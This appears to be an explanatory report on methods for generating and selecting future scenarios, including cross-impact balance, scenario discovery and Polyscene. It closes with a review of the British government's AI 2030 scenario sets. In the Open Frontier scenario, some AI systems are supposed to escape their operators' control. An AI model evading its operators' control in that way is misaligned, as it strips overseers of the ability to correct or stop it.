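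Cross-impact balance also lets positive effects offset negative ones, but only when they act on the same factor. In the first world, permissive rules lower trust, but investment raises it by more. If everything else had worked against that level of trust, strong support for the rules could not have made up for it. Planners still have to rule out flat contradictions separately, because enough positive effects could outweigh even a −3.

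The result depends heavily on the +2 score for the effect of strong investment on high trust. If that score were +1, the two effects on trust would cancel, and both worlds would pass only on a tie. If it were 0, none of the eight worlds would pass. The favourable world would fail because permissive rules would lower trust and nothing would offset them. The unfavourable world would fail because strict rules would raise trust and, again, nothing would offset them.

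The planners can see what happens in that case by repeatedly moving every factor to the level the others favour. Permissive rules bring investment but erode trust, so the authority tightens them. Under strict rules, investment dries up but trust recovers, so the authority relaxes the rules and the loop begins again. A board might learn more from this loop than from either stable world, since it would have to decide whether its depots could survive stricter rules.

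Mirrored scores are convenient, but they can affect which worlds pass. Weimer-Jehle proves that when every score is mirrored, opposite worlds always pass or fail together, so once the planners' first world passed, the second had to pass too. Suppose instead that strong investment raises trust by +2 but weak investment leaves it unchanged, since few residents know how much anyone is investing. Strict rules then raise trust in the unfavourable world, so low trust fails the check there and only the favourable world passes. A board might conclude that its bad case was impossible, even though the planners had changed only a guess about what residents notice.

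An incoherent scenario is often hard to repair. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances influence one another's opinions on a public question, and each may agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations are coherent. He starts with a combination in which two people's opinions conflict with those their friends favour, and changes both to match. This creates a conflict for someone else, and it takes five rounds of changes to reach a coherent combination. By then all five people have changed their opinion. A planner who corrects the one assumption that looks wrong may likewise end up with a different scenario.

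Real applications are larger. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues give 10 to 20 factors as typical, with two to four levels each, which can mean billions of combinations. Researchers worldwide now use the method, mostly for energy, climate and sustainability, according to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute that maintains it. ZIRIUS has also used it to study threats to the supply of medicines.

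### What the method found in climate scenarios

Climate researchers have used cross-impact balance to check two generations of their own scenarios. The older set is from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, which published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 based on four storylines. The A2 storyline described a divided world with a growing population and slow technical change. The A1 storyline had three versions with different energy technologies, including a version that relied heavily on fossil fuels.

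*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) tested these storylines and found that the four varied widely in internal consistency and that the set contained too few scenarios of highly carbon-intensive development. The IPCC's writers had therefore included doubtful futures and left out coherent ones, and omissions are much harder for readers to notice.

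This doesn't show that high-carbon futures were likely, and anyone who filled in the table today would probably give coal less support.

The newer set, the SSPs, consists of pathways that differ in how hard it is to cut emissions and to adapt. While the pathways were still being prepared, researchers used the method to look for coherent versions of all five types. They surveyed 74 specialists, 25 of whom replied in time, and chose 13 factors from the answers, including population, income, carbon intensity and quality of government. Each factor could have a low, medium or high trend, which gave 1,594,323 combinations.

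The scoring table needed 1,404 judgements. Nineteen experts each scored between 108 and 216 links in their own field, and those who attended a workshop scored 108 in an hour or less. The researchers then gave every combination an inconsistency score, which measures how far its worst-fitting factor falls short of the level that the other factors favour. A score of 0 means the combination passes. The best thousand combinations scored between 0 and 9, and the worst scored 93 or more.

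All five types of pathway appeared among the thousand best combinations. The experts formed two panels. By the first panel's scores, cutting emissions and adapting were about equally difficult in 850 of these combinations, while in the other 150 one was easy and the other hard. Adaptation was easy under good government and hard under poor government, and the second panel's scores gave the same result.

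The least expected world combines poor government with rapid innovation and clean energy. There, new technology cuts emissions but does little for education or extreme poverty. The two panels disagreed about the role of innovation, so this result is less secure than the one about government.

The mixed worlds are rare in this list, but that is no evidence that they are improbable. The cut-off at a thousand was arbitrary and admitted combinations that fail the strict rule. The researchers also found that their choice of factors and weights could strongly affect a combination's type. They could find no particular logic behind the large population and good government in their versions of the fifth type, where adapting is easy but cutting emissions is hard. The exercise does establish that a coherent version of each type exists, if the experts were roughly right about the links.

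### Objections and replies

The scores are opinions, and Weimer-Jehle accepts in his book that the method studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself. *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* describes the traditional ways of developing the logic of climate scenarios as very subjective. Workshop discussions also rest on opinions, but they usually leave no record of them. With a table, a sceptic can change the score for investment and trust and see what happens.

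Some differences between experts also don't affect which scenarios pass. If an expert doubles every score, the same scenarios pass, because the check depends only on how the levels compare with each other. Where experts disagree about the direction of an effect, planners can run the check with each version of the table, as the climate researchers did with their two panels.

Weimer-Jehle's book also cites a comparison with psychology. Since the 1950s psychologists have compared expert discussion with a fixed rule applied to the case data as ways of predicting, for instance, whether an offender will reoffend. The evidence favours the rule. Psychologists can check such predictions against what happened, but nobody can yet do that for a scenario for 2050. The comparison is a reason to let a computer combine the judgements, but it doesn't show that the judgements are right.

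A newer idea is to get the scores from AI. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses simulated experts to fill in the table for a period from 2025 to 2050. This is much cheaper than a workshop, so planners could repeat the exercise many times to see which scores vary. But experts simulated by the same model may share its mistakes, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among 19 people from different fields.

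A second objection is that links which hold today may not hold after a sudden break. Weimer-Jehle lists the assumption of stable trends among the method's limits. The drone company's favourable world is coherent until a drone kills someone in 2036. Residents may then stop caring how much the industry spends on quieter aircraft. The score for investment and trust would fall from +2 to 0, and no world would pass the coherence check any more.

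Planners can handle a break by filling in one table for the years before it and another for the years after. Weimer-Jehle's book shows how to add a surprise, such as a global economic crisis, to an existing table, and *AI-Simulated Expert Panels* includes shocks that alter the scores partway through. These methods work only for breaks that somebody has thought of.

Strict filters can also remove the surprising futures that planners most need. Shell's planners in 1971 could not conceive of the oil prices that followed, so a consistency table built from their judgements would have ruled those prices out. The Finnish organisation had a milder version of this problem. It wanted to include a few levels that weren't necessarily in any of the most consistent combinations, so the project group chose the final five scenarios by hand.

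On the other hand, a systematic search can find futures that intuition overlooks, as it did with the carbon-intensive ones. The danger comes mainly from rejecting a future outright because it fails the test. It is more useful to work out what would have to change to make it coherent. The disliked but booming drone industry passes if two of the links disappear. The national government would have to take over the flight rules, so that local distrust no longer affected them, and companies would have to spend their money on larger aircraft instead of quieter ones. The planners then have a more interesting scenario than the one that failed, and they know which two developments it depends on.

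### Checking the numbers and dates

A scenario can pass all these tests and still be numerically impossible, because phrases like "strong investment" don't give amounts that can be checked. In most of the 16 energy studies that Weimer-Jehle and colleagues reviewed, the researchers turned the words into numbers with the help of experts, stakeholders or published work. One Portuguese team also included a sketch of the future energy system in its stories, compared it with what a model calculated from the rest of the story, and analysed the differences. Such comparisons are useful only if someone then corrects the story. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues say researchers rarely take this step, though they often recommend it.

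The drone planners can do most of this with a calculator. At 8 per cent growth, the region's 2.1 million adults receive 46.6 million small parcels in 2046, or about 22 each, which is high but not absurd. The planners then check the fleet size. Drones may carry 32.6 million parcels in the supportive case, and the company might deliver half of them. If each aircraft carries one parcel at a time and makes 20 flights a day on 300 days a year, the company needs about 2,700 aircraft. If it can afford only 500 in the scenario, it can make only 3 million deliveries that year.

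Dates need a similar check. Suppose the authority opens the suburbs in January 2030 and the company starts delivering there that spring. If a depot takes two years to build, the company must have started building in 2028, before it knew what the rules would be. Either the deliveries have to start later, or the scenario needs a reason for the board to have taken the risk. To avoid such errors, the Finnish planners wrote a three-phase timeline from 2018 to 2030 for each scenario and drew diagrams of what influenced what.

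Cross-impact balance in its basic form doesn't check dates, since it tests one picture of the future at a time. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) proposes a version for several periods. Planners should also avoid reading the steps of a loop as years. Weimer-Jehle notes that the order in which factors change doesn't affect which scenarios pass, but it may affect the loops. In the drone example, all the factors changed at once, and investment rose and fell. If rules and trust always react before investors do, rules and trust keep looping but investment stays strong.

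### Making the scenarios comparable

The scenarios in a set also have to be coherent with one another, or readers will mistake differences in how the scenarios were set up for differences between futures. All the drone company's scenarios should start from the same market and flight rules in 2026 and count only parcels under 3 kg. They should also state revenue in the same year's money. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, revenue for 2046 looks almost 50 per cent larger in 2046 money than in 2026 money.

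Shared inputs, like the drone company's single figure for adults, also help in checking coherence. The IPCC's team used the same population and economic growth figures in many of its emissions scenarios, so any difference in emissions between those scenarios had to come from something else, such as energy technology or the design of the models.

If the adult population figure doesn't fit a scenario, for instance because the region's largest employer has closed, the drone planners should lower it for that scenario and note the change next to the result. They should also report deliveries per adult.

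## Choosing how many scenarios to keep

The Finnish emergency planners' table has ten factors with four levels each, which gives 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Adding another four-level factor would quadruple the total. At one minute per combination, a board member would need about two years to read them all without a break.

Removing the incoherent combinations can still leave thousands. Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025), in *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, note that this step can eliminate as much as 99 per cent of them, but that would still leave 10,000 out of a million. There are about 800 million billion ways to choose five scenarios from 10,000. Users can compare only a few, so planners have to decide how many to keep and which ones.

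### How many scenarios people can use

Seeve and Vilkkumaa give three to five scenarios as typical, and Abdelwahed and colleagues report the same range for scenario workshops. The British government kept five of 32 candidates for its recent AI scenarios.

| Scenarios | Pairs to compare | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | The contrast is stark and easy to remember | Readers can't separate the effects of two factors and may think the future has to be one or the other |
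| Three | 3 | There is room for a baseline and a case on each side | Readers tend to take the middle case as the forecast |
| Four | 6 | The set fills a two-by-two grid and has no middle case | The corners of a grid leave out ordinary futures |
| Five | 10 | The set can hold a grid and a baseline, or four main cases and a surprise | The stories take longer to write and are harder to keep apart |
| Six or more | 15 or more | Specialists can study finer differences | A board that meets once a year may not remember them all |

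The number of pairs matters less if readers don't need to compare every scenario with every other. EIA's outlook has a baseline and ten side cases, which make 55 pairs, but a reader can compare each side case with the baseline and ignore the other 45 pairs. Shell's planners presented six scenarios in 1972 but grouped them into two families, so managers could start by comparing the two families. The seven new climate scenarios are mainly for research teams, who can study one scenario for months.

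The evidence for keeping three to five scenarios is thin. Seeve and Vilkkumaa cite two earlier papers for the claim that people find it difficult to compare many scenarios, and one of those papers proposes its own selection method. The consultant Peter Schwartz's advice to use no more than three or four scenarios, each built around two or three uncertainties, is a practitioner's rule of thumb. Miller's limit of about seven items doesn't settle the number either, because it could apply to the factors within a scenario as easily as to the scenarios, and four scenarios with ten factors each contain 40 facts. Lempert (2013) wrote that most scenario practice is not well grounded in the behavioural and decision sciences.

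Keeping three to five scenarios seems like a sensible custom, but there is little reason to treat those limits as exact. To test the range properly, researchers would give similar groups three, five or eight scenarios on the same problem, then compare what they remembered and how well they decided.

### Letting experts vote

The simplest way to choose is to let experts vote on the candidates. Voting is quick, and people are more likely to use scenarios they helped choose. The experts may also have good reasons that a formula would miss, such as wanting one scenario close to business as usual or one that describes the future they hope for.

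However, voting for individual scenarios can produce a poor set. Suppose the drone company asks ten specialists to pick three combinations each. Seven expect 5 per cent growth and 40 per cent of routes open, so they all pick the same three combinations, which share those levels and differ only in the regional economy or the presence of a rival. The other three specialists each pick different combinations. The three shared picks win with seven votes each, leaving the company with three versions of its baseline.

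The vote measured which futures the specialists found most credible, but the company needed scenarios that complement one another. It could instead ask the specialists to vote on complete sets, or choose one scenario at a time and, after each choice, exclude candidates that share most of its levels. Both methods still rely on the specialists' judgment of what matters, so the final set will miss any possibility they all overlook.

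### Covering every level

Seeve and Vilkkumaa's method finds the fewest combinations that together include every level of every factor in the table at least once. Mathematicians call this a set-cover problem. When several sets are equally small, the method picks the one whose least consistent scenario has the highest consistency score, and it breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest scores.

The electricity company may face any of four kinds of competitors, and a scenario can contain only one kind, so covering them all takes at least four scenarios. The table lists the six most consistent combinations and, for each, the level, if any, that appears in none of the other five. The three numbers in each combination are the levels for competitors, customer loss and digitalisation.

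| Combination | Consistency score | Level that none of the other five contains |
|---|---|---|
| [1 1 1] | 3 | None |
| [4 3 3] | 2.67 | None |
| [1 2 1] | 2.33 | Middle rate of customer loss |
| [2 1 1] | 2.33 | Competitors, level 2 |
| [3 3 3] | 2.33 | Competitors, level 3 |
| [4 3 2] | 2.33 | Middle speed of digitalisation |

Each of the four combinations scoring 2.33 contains a level that appears nowhere else in the list, so a complete set must include all four. Together, they also contain every level in the two top-scoring combinations, [1 1 1] and [4 3 3]. The levels of [1 1 1] appear in [1 2 1] and [2 1 1], and those of [4 3 3] appear in [4 3 2] and [3 3 3]. The method therefore leaves out these two, although they are the most coherent futures on the list.

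The company can bring back the top-scoring scenarios if it also considers the seven combinations that score 2. It could then choose [1 1 1], [4 3 3], [3 3 2] and [2 2 1], which also cover every level. This set has a higher average score, 2.42 against 2.33, but its weakest scenarios score only 2, so Seeve and Vilkkumaa's method rules it out. That preference is reasonable if the board will read all four stories, since one unconvincing story could make it doubt the others. A company that wanted its most coherent future included could reasonably choose this set instead, or add [1 1 1] to the earlier set as a fifth scenario.

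Once the method has found a set of the smallest possible size, adding lower-scoring candidates can't improve the answer, so the search doesn't have to cover the whole table. In the electricity example with all six factors, the hundred most consistent combinations were enough. One of the final four scores 1.33, compared with 1.73 for the best combination in the table.

One drawback is that the number of scenarios depends on how finely the planners divide their factors. If the drone planners split the flight rules into five levels instead of three, they would need at least five scenarios, even though the world would be no more uncertain.

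A set can also include every level and still leave out most combinations of levels. Three scenarios can cover all the drone company's levels of growth and flight rules by pairing 2 per cent growth with 20 per cent of routes, 5 with 40, and 8 with 70. But these are a worst, a middle and a best case, and they leave out both mixed worlds. The Finnish emergency planners' table contains 720 pairs of levels, and four scenarios that covered all 40 levels could contain at most 180 of those pairs, or a quarter.

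The Finnish planners could have had such a set of four, but they wanted five scenarios and picked them by hand. To help them choose, the consultants' software plotted the 10,000 most consistent combinations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. A flat map can't show every difference between combinations of ten factors, and this one preserved only about 31 per cent of the variation. It showed the distances between the first four chosen scenarios well, but hid most of the difference between the third and the fifth. Users therefore had to check the actual factor levels before deciding that two scenarios were alike.

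### Spreading the scenarios out

Planners can also choose the scenarios that differ most from one another. The simplest measure of the distance between two scenarios is the number of factors on which their levels differ. Planners then need to combine these distances into a score for the whole set, and an average can hide near-duplicates. Suppose three scenarios use four factors. If the distances between them are 1, 4 and 4, the average is 3, but two of the scenarios are almost the same. If the distances are all 3, the average is also 3, but there are no near-duplicates. The smallest distance is 1 in the first set and 3 in the second, so it shows which set contains near-duplicates.

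Choosing scenarios for diversity can exclude the most likely levels. If planners measure distance in steps between levels, the drone company's four most different combinations of growth and routes are the corners of the grid. No scenario then includes 5 per cent growth or 40 per cent of routes, although the planners consider each the most likely level of its factor. Seeve and Vilkkumaa likewise criticise earlier methods that maximise distance for sometimes dropping levels that participants thought relevant and plausible.

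In 2016, Carlsen and colleagues proposed a method for exploring scenario spaces by searching for the most diverse set of scenarios. They applied it to the storylines behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios and found that the storylines could have been more diverse. They argued that climate research needs diverse scenarios because cutting emissions and adapting to a changed climate will both be difficult.

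In a later and more favourable comparison, *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) found that six major global sets were relatively diverse. The two findings are compatible, since a set can be fairly diverse without being the most diverse possible. They also describe a trade-off in which a larger set may cover more possible futures but contain more repetition. A good diversity score has limited meaning, because the measure can only use the factors and levels in the table.

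Aalto and colleagues treat each factor as a continuous scale instead of dividing it into levels. They set the expected outcome at 0 and the extremes at −2 and 2, and assume that outcomes follow a bell curve. For each pair of factors, they use expert judgment or past data to estimate a correlation, which measures how closely the two move together. Ten factors need only 45 correlations, compared with the 720 scores in the Finnish table.

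The method then finds the directions in which the factors vary most together, known as principal components, and places scenarios along them. Suppose the drone planners estimate a correlation of 0.6 between market growth and permissive flight rules. The main direction runs from a weak market with strict rules to a strong market with permissive ones, and it accounts for 80 per cent of the variation. Scenarios at its two ends closely resemble the company's non-supportive and supportive cases. The mixed worlds lie along the other direction, which accounts for the remaining 20 per cent.

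Aalto and colleagues point out that planners can later compare these assumptions with events if they collect enough forecasts and wait several years. The assumptions suit some factors better than others. Market growth may roughly follow a bell curve, but the authority will either open the suburbs or keep them closed, and there may be no outcome in between.

Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario search*, used optimisation to find scenarios that were diverse, plausible and comprehensive at the same time. They tested the method on Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods, so the results are hard to guess from the inputs. The method could produce more diverse, plausible and comprehensive scenarios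 than scenario grids, stock stories or clustering, which groups similar model results together.

This result is useful, but the method was tested on criteria it was built to maximise, which made it easier to score well. The test also used a simple model in which a researcher can run as many futures as the computer allows, but a planner writing stories about politics or public opinion usually has no such model. The comparison measured the qualities of the scenarios, so it can't show whether using them leads to better decisions.

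### Finding where a plan fails

Unlike these methods, scenario discovery takes account of what the planner intends to do. Researchers at RAND developed it in the early 2000s. Analysts start with the plan and run a model many times, often thousands, with different inputs. They mark the runs in which the plan fails, then look for a few simple rules that describe the inputs in those runs. These rules become the outline of a scenario. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) sets out the usual steps and the three measures for judging the rules.

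Coverage is the share of all failures that the rules capture. Density is the share of the runs inside the rules that are failures. Written as formulas:

coverage = failures inside the rules ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the rules ÷ all runs inside the rules

Interpretability is how easily people can understand and use the rules. It has no agreed formula, so analysts measure it indirectly, for example by counting the factors in the rules or the separate regions the rules describe.

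The drone company can try this with 84 runs. Its planners use seven growth rates, from 2 to 8 per cent, and six shares of routes, from 20 to 70 per cent in steps of ten. They run each combination without a rival and with one that takes half of the parcels open to drones. The runs include futures with both a rival and strict rules, which the planners had earlier ruled out on a doubtful judgement. If the new depots pay for themselves only when the company has at least 5 million parcels within reach in 2046, the plan fails in 22 of the 84 runs.

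| Rules | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 22 | 100% | 26% |
| A rival arrives | 42 | 18 | 82% | 43% |
| A rival arrives and at most 40% of routes are open | 21 | 15 | 68% | 71% |
| A rival arrives, at most 40% of routes are open and growth is at most 5% | 12 | 11 | 50% | 92% |

Each added rule raises density and lowers coverage. With all three rules, the company knows fairly precisely when its plan is in trouble, but the rules miss half of the failures. The rule about a rival covers most of the failures on its own, but the plan succeeds in more than half of the runs that fit it. Each rule also gives the board one more condition to remember.

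The planners can improve coverage by describing a second region. If they keep the rules about a rival and 40 per cent of routes, and add a region with 20 per cent of routes and growth of at most 4 per cent, the two regions contain 24 runs, 18 of which are failures. Coverage rises from 68 to 82 per cent, and density rises slightly, to 75 per cent. Interpretability falls, because the board now has two kinds of failure to understand. The second region may still be worth adding, since the failures it describes can happen without a rival.

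A density of 71 per cent means that the plan failed in 71 per cent of the runs in which a rival arrived and at most 40 per cent of routes were open. It isn't the probability that the plan will fail under those conditions, because the planners chose the runs and gave them equal weight. If they had included more runs with high growth, the density would be lower, but the real chance of failure would be the same.

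The most common program for finding the rules is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from the edge of one factor's range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. When no further cut helps, it tests whether putting some slices back would improve the result. An alternative, CART, repeatedly splits the runs in two at the point that best separates failures from successes. It is fully automatic but often produces many small groups, and choosing the best split at each step may miss a better overall pattern.

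Both programs describe failures with limits on single factors, but real failures often depend on a trade-off between factors. If a rival arrives, the drone company needs 70 per cent of routes open when the market grows by 2 per cent, but only 30 per cent when it grows by 8 per cent. The rule "at most 40 per cent of routes" sets the same limit for both growth rates, so it leaves out three failures in slow markets and includes six successes, mostly in fast ones.

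A program could draw slanted boundaries instead, by adding several factors together in one rule. ter Horst and colleagues tested a newer program that does this on eight artificial shapes with known boundaries, some of them slanted or curved. They also blurred the boundaries and added irrelevant factors. The newer program did not outperform PRIM and CART. Its rules would also be hard to explain to a board. One rule in their illustrations compares a weighted sum of economic growth, fuel price and investment risk with a threshold. Knowing the shapes' true boundaries makes the comparison fair, but a real planning model may have boundaries unlike any of them.

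Scenario discovery can return many similar failures. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) therefore combined it with a search for scenarios that differed from one another as well as exposing weak points in a plan. They applied this approach to infrastructure meant to withstand climate change in three African river basins, the Volta, the Orange and the Zambezi. They introduced the criteria one at a time so they could see how each changed the selection.

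The drone company, for example, would pick failures with different causes. If a rival is present, its plan fails at 2 per cent growth and 40 per cent of routes open, and also at 8 per cent growth and 20 per cent of routes open. The company might respond to the weak market in the first case by closing depots, and to the strict rules in the second by flying larger loads on the few open routes. A board would learn more from this pair than from two weak markets whose growth differed by 1 percentage point.

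The selection depends on the plan. If the board decides to build half as many depots, the plan may no longer fail in the same scenarios, and the planners have to run the search again. A set made only of failures would also leave out the futures in which the company should have built more, so the planners need at least one scenario chosen for another reason.

### One scenario for each reachable outcome

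Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, derives the number of scenarios from the analyst's model. The analyst lists the actors, their goals, the possible events and what each event changes. The analyst also chooses the facts that distinguish one future from another, such as whether two countries are at war, and limits the number of events in a story. The program then returns one scenario for each outcome that a believable story can reach within that limit, even if several stories lead to it.

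In a test on wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, the program started from the situation on 1 January 2021. The six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can end at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 possible outcomes. The analysts defined 65 types of event, from public statements to armed attacks.

| Limit on events | Outcomes reached |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 |
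| 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 11 |

With a limit of five events, five of the 15 pairs went to war in at least one scenario. Three of those five had fought by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs had fought by then.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because seven pairs, including the three that went to war, were already hostile or tense in the starting data. A random choice of five from those seven would include all three wars 29 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for a random choice from all the pairs. Abdelwahed and colleagues also chose the six countries after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not an independent test of the program.

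The limit also excludes combinations that need longer scenarios. In June 2025, the war between Russia and Ukraine overlapped with the war between Iran and the United States. No five-event scenario contained both wars, but the seven-event set did. The user therefore still chooses the number of scenarios indirectly, by setting the limit and deciding which facts count as differences.

The other test covered shipping disruptions on four routes, through the Suez and Panama canals, the Strait of Hormuz and Baltimore's harbour. With a limit of five events, each route had three outcomes: closure, diversion of ships, or both. The Suez set included the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. It did not include the production stops at European factories of Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin in January 2024, because a stop in the model had to follow a disruption,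 three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. Even a limit of seven events gave the same three outcomes.

A scenario can also have the right outcome but the wrong cause. In the Suez scenario, ships diverted because something had blocked the canal, which the authorities later cleared. In reality, they diverted because of attacks on shipping. A manufacturer that relied on this scenario would usefully have prepared for late parts, but it would have been watching for accidents in the canal, not for attacks on shipping. For Panama, the program could not produce the actual response to the drought, which was to move some cargo by rail, because the analysts had not included a railway in the model. None of the three Hormuz outcomes had occurred when the check ended on 1 January 2026, before that year's Hormuz crisis.

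Polyscene excludes the outcome that the user already expects, because its rules require every scenario to challenge that expectation. The war set, for example, contains no scenario in which all six countries stay at peace. Planners who want a baseline have to add it themselves. Planners also have to choose which scenarios to cut if eight or eleven are too many, because the program doesn't rank its results.

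### Analyse many, tell few, publish what was left out

Combining a large scenario set with a small one is easier than choosing between them. A computer can test a plan against thousands of scenarios, but the board needs a few it can remember. Guivarch, Le Gallic and Bauer (2022) argue in *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* that analysing large collections of climate scenarios can produce new and more robust findings. Planners can then use a small set to explain those findings to people who won't study the whole collection.

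Readers of a small set usually can't tell whether the planners left out a future because it was incoherent, repetitive or unwelcome to management. Planners can show why by publishing the rejected candidates with the reasons. Other people can then apply a different method to the same candidates, which would be useful because, according to Aalto and colleagues, no criteria for the final choice are widely established. *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering* reports that researchers have done little work on evaluating scenarios after generating them.

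The drone company's planners keep four scenarios. The first three are the baseline, with 10.6 million parcels within the company's reach in 2046; the supportive case, with 32.6 million; and the non-supportive case, with 3.0 million. The fourth adds a rival to the baseline, which leaves the company 5.3 million parcels, barely enough to pay for the depots. The planners include it because a rival was present in 18 of the 22 failures, and none of the other three scenarios includes one.

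A table at the back of the board's report gives the results of the other 80 runs, with a reason for leaving out each group. The entry for 8 per cent growth with 20 per cent of routes open reads: "Close to the baseline in total parcels, but each route carries nearly twice as many. Look at this case again before ordering aircraft."

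## How recent scenario sets for AI were built

Nobody has a formula for the future of AI like the short one the drone company uses to calculate its outcomes, so people who build AI scenarios depend on expert judgement at almost every step. The British government has published two sets of these scenarios, along with much of the working. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the first set, which the office built in 2023 for an international summit on AI safety. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, revises that set. Both sets stop at 2030, although the revision adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario.

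### From 32 combinations to five

The office consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. Workshops and desk research produced 27 uncertainties, which the office sorted into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

The office then gave each of the five two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low outcome was AI that still works by "call and response" under human supervision, and the high outcome was AI that acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals. The office admitted that this was unrealistically simple, but it needed a manageable number of combinations and could put the detail back later.

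Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2^5, or 32, combinations. The office narrowed these down by morphological analysis, checking 40 pairs of outcomes. Each pair appears in eight combinations, so ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the 32. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to help choose the final five. The office then replaced the two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty with scores from 1 to 5 and wrote the stories.

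The method chapter gives these counts but doesn't name the struck pairs or the eight candidates that lost the vote. Readers can't tell whether a missing future was ruled out as incoherent or voted out. Half of the 32 combinations had high international cooperation, yet none of the final five scores more than 3 for it. Incoherence probably wasn't the main reason, since the Government Office for Science says it deliberately avoided largely benign futures. It did so because most of the experts thought that reaching one would take new policy, and the scenarios include no new British policy.

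### What the 2026 revision changed

The revision has six axes of uncertainty. The old axis for use combined how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs, so the office made labour displacement a separate axis. It also moved constraints such as scarce chips and data into the capability axis, and renamed the safety axis "security".

The table gives the 2026 scores, with the 2023 score of the nearest earlier scenario in brackets. A high access score means many companies compete at the frontier and anyone can afford their systems. A high displacement score means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

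| 2026 scenario | Nearest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 (1) | 3 (1) | 4 (4) | 1 (2) | 1 | 3 (3) |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 3 | 2 (2) |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 (4) | 1 (1) | 4 (5) | 5 (3) | 4 | 1 (1) |
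| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 (5) | 2 (1) | 1 (4) | 4 (5) | 5 | 1 (2) |

The office says it used the same methodology as in 2023. A repeat of the screening would have started from 64 combinations of extremes, but the office reports no such count, no new shortlist and no second vote. It describes reviewing the old uncertainties, rewriting the evidence behind them, and testing the new stories in workshops and peer review. The scores also suggest that it edited the old set. Open Frontier matches the "Wild West" of 2023 on every shared axis except capability. An annex traces four of the five scenarios to earlier ones and explains that a fifth old scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, went into Take-Off. (The same annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3.)

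Editing the old set saves work, and departments that used it will recognise the new one. But if this is what happened, nobody screened labour displacement against the other five axes, and a good combination rejected in 2023 was unlikely to be included later.

The revision describes in words how the uncertainties affect one another, much as a cross-impact table does in numbers. For example, the more secure AI is, the more autonomy people give it, and the more workers it replaces. Augmented Growth has the highest security score in the set but a displacement score of only 2, so something else must protect jobs in that scenario. The office cites the law, a public preference for dealing with people, and a shortage of computing power, but concedes that these may not last through the 2030s.

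The Government Office for Science's scenarios have no single baseline. They follow three paths for AI capability, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, and the two middle scenarios come closest to a continued trend. The foreword calls the whole set a "shared baseline", but the phrase there means a common starting point for government departments. The office treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its work, a choice other planners would dispute.

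British policy is hard to leave out of a scenario. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain is a member, so its government must have agreed to them. An official who wanted to test whether Britain should back such standards would find them already in the scenario.

### Different futures at the same level of capability

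Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability. In both, by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent assistant, but people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. Any difference between the two scenarios must therefore come from factors other than capability.

In Slow Burn, legal liability, public opposition and unreliable systems keep firms from giving AI much autonomy. The economy gains little, few people lose their jobs, and cyber defences generally keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Firms adapt them cheaply and productivity rises considerably, but so do layoffs in finance, technology and professional services. Criminals and hostile states use the same models, and some systems escape their operators' control.

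Open Frontier is the supportive case for a British start-up that wants cheap AI, but the non-supportive case for the officials who protect hospitals from cyberattacks.

The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3, which means that AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. About half of businesses have adopted it in Augmented Growth, and a majority in Transformation Economy. Even so, the economy grows more slowly in Transformation Economy, because only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, the rest spend less, and much of the profit goes abroad to the two American companies that supply the leading systems. In Augmented Growth, several AI companies compete, most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s.

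Computing power is scarcer in the Augmented Growth scenario, which limits how fast firms can automate. This slows the spread of AI but gives the labour market time to adjust, which supports the incomes of British workers.

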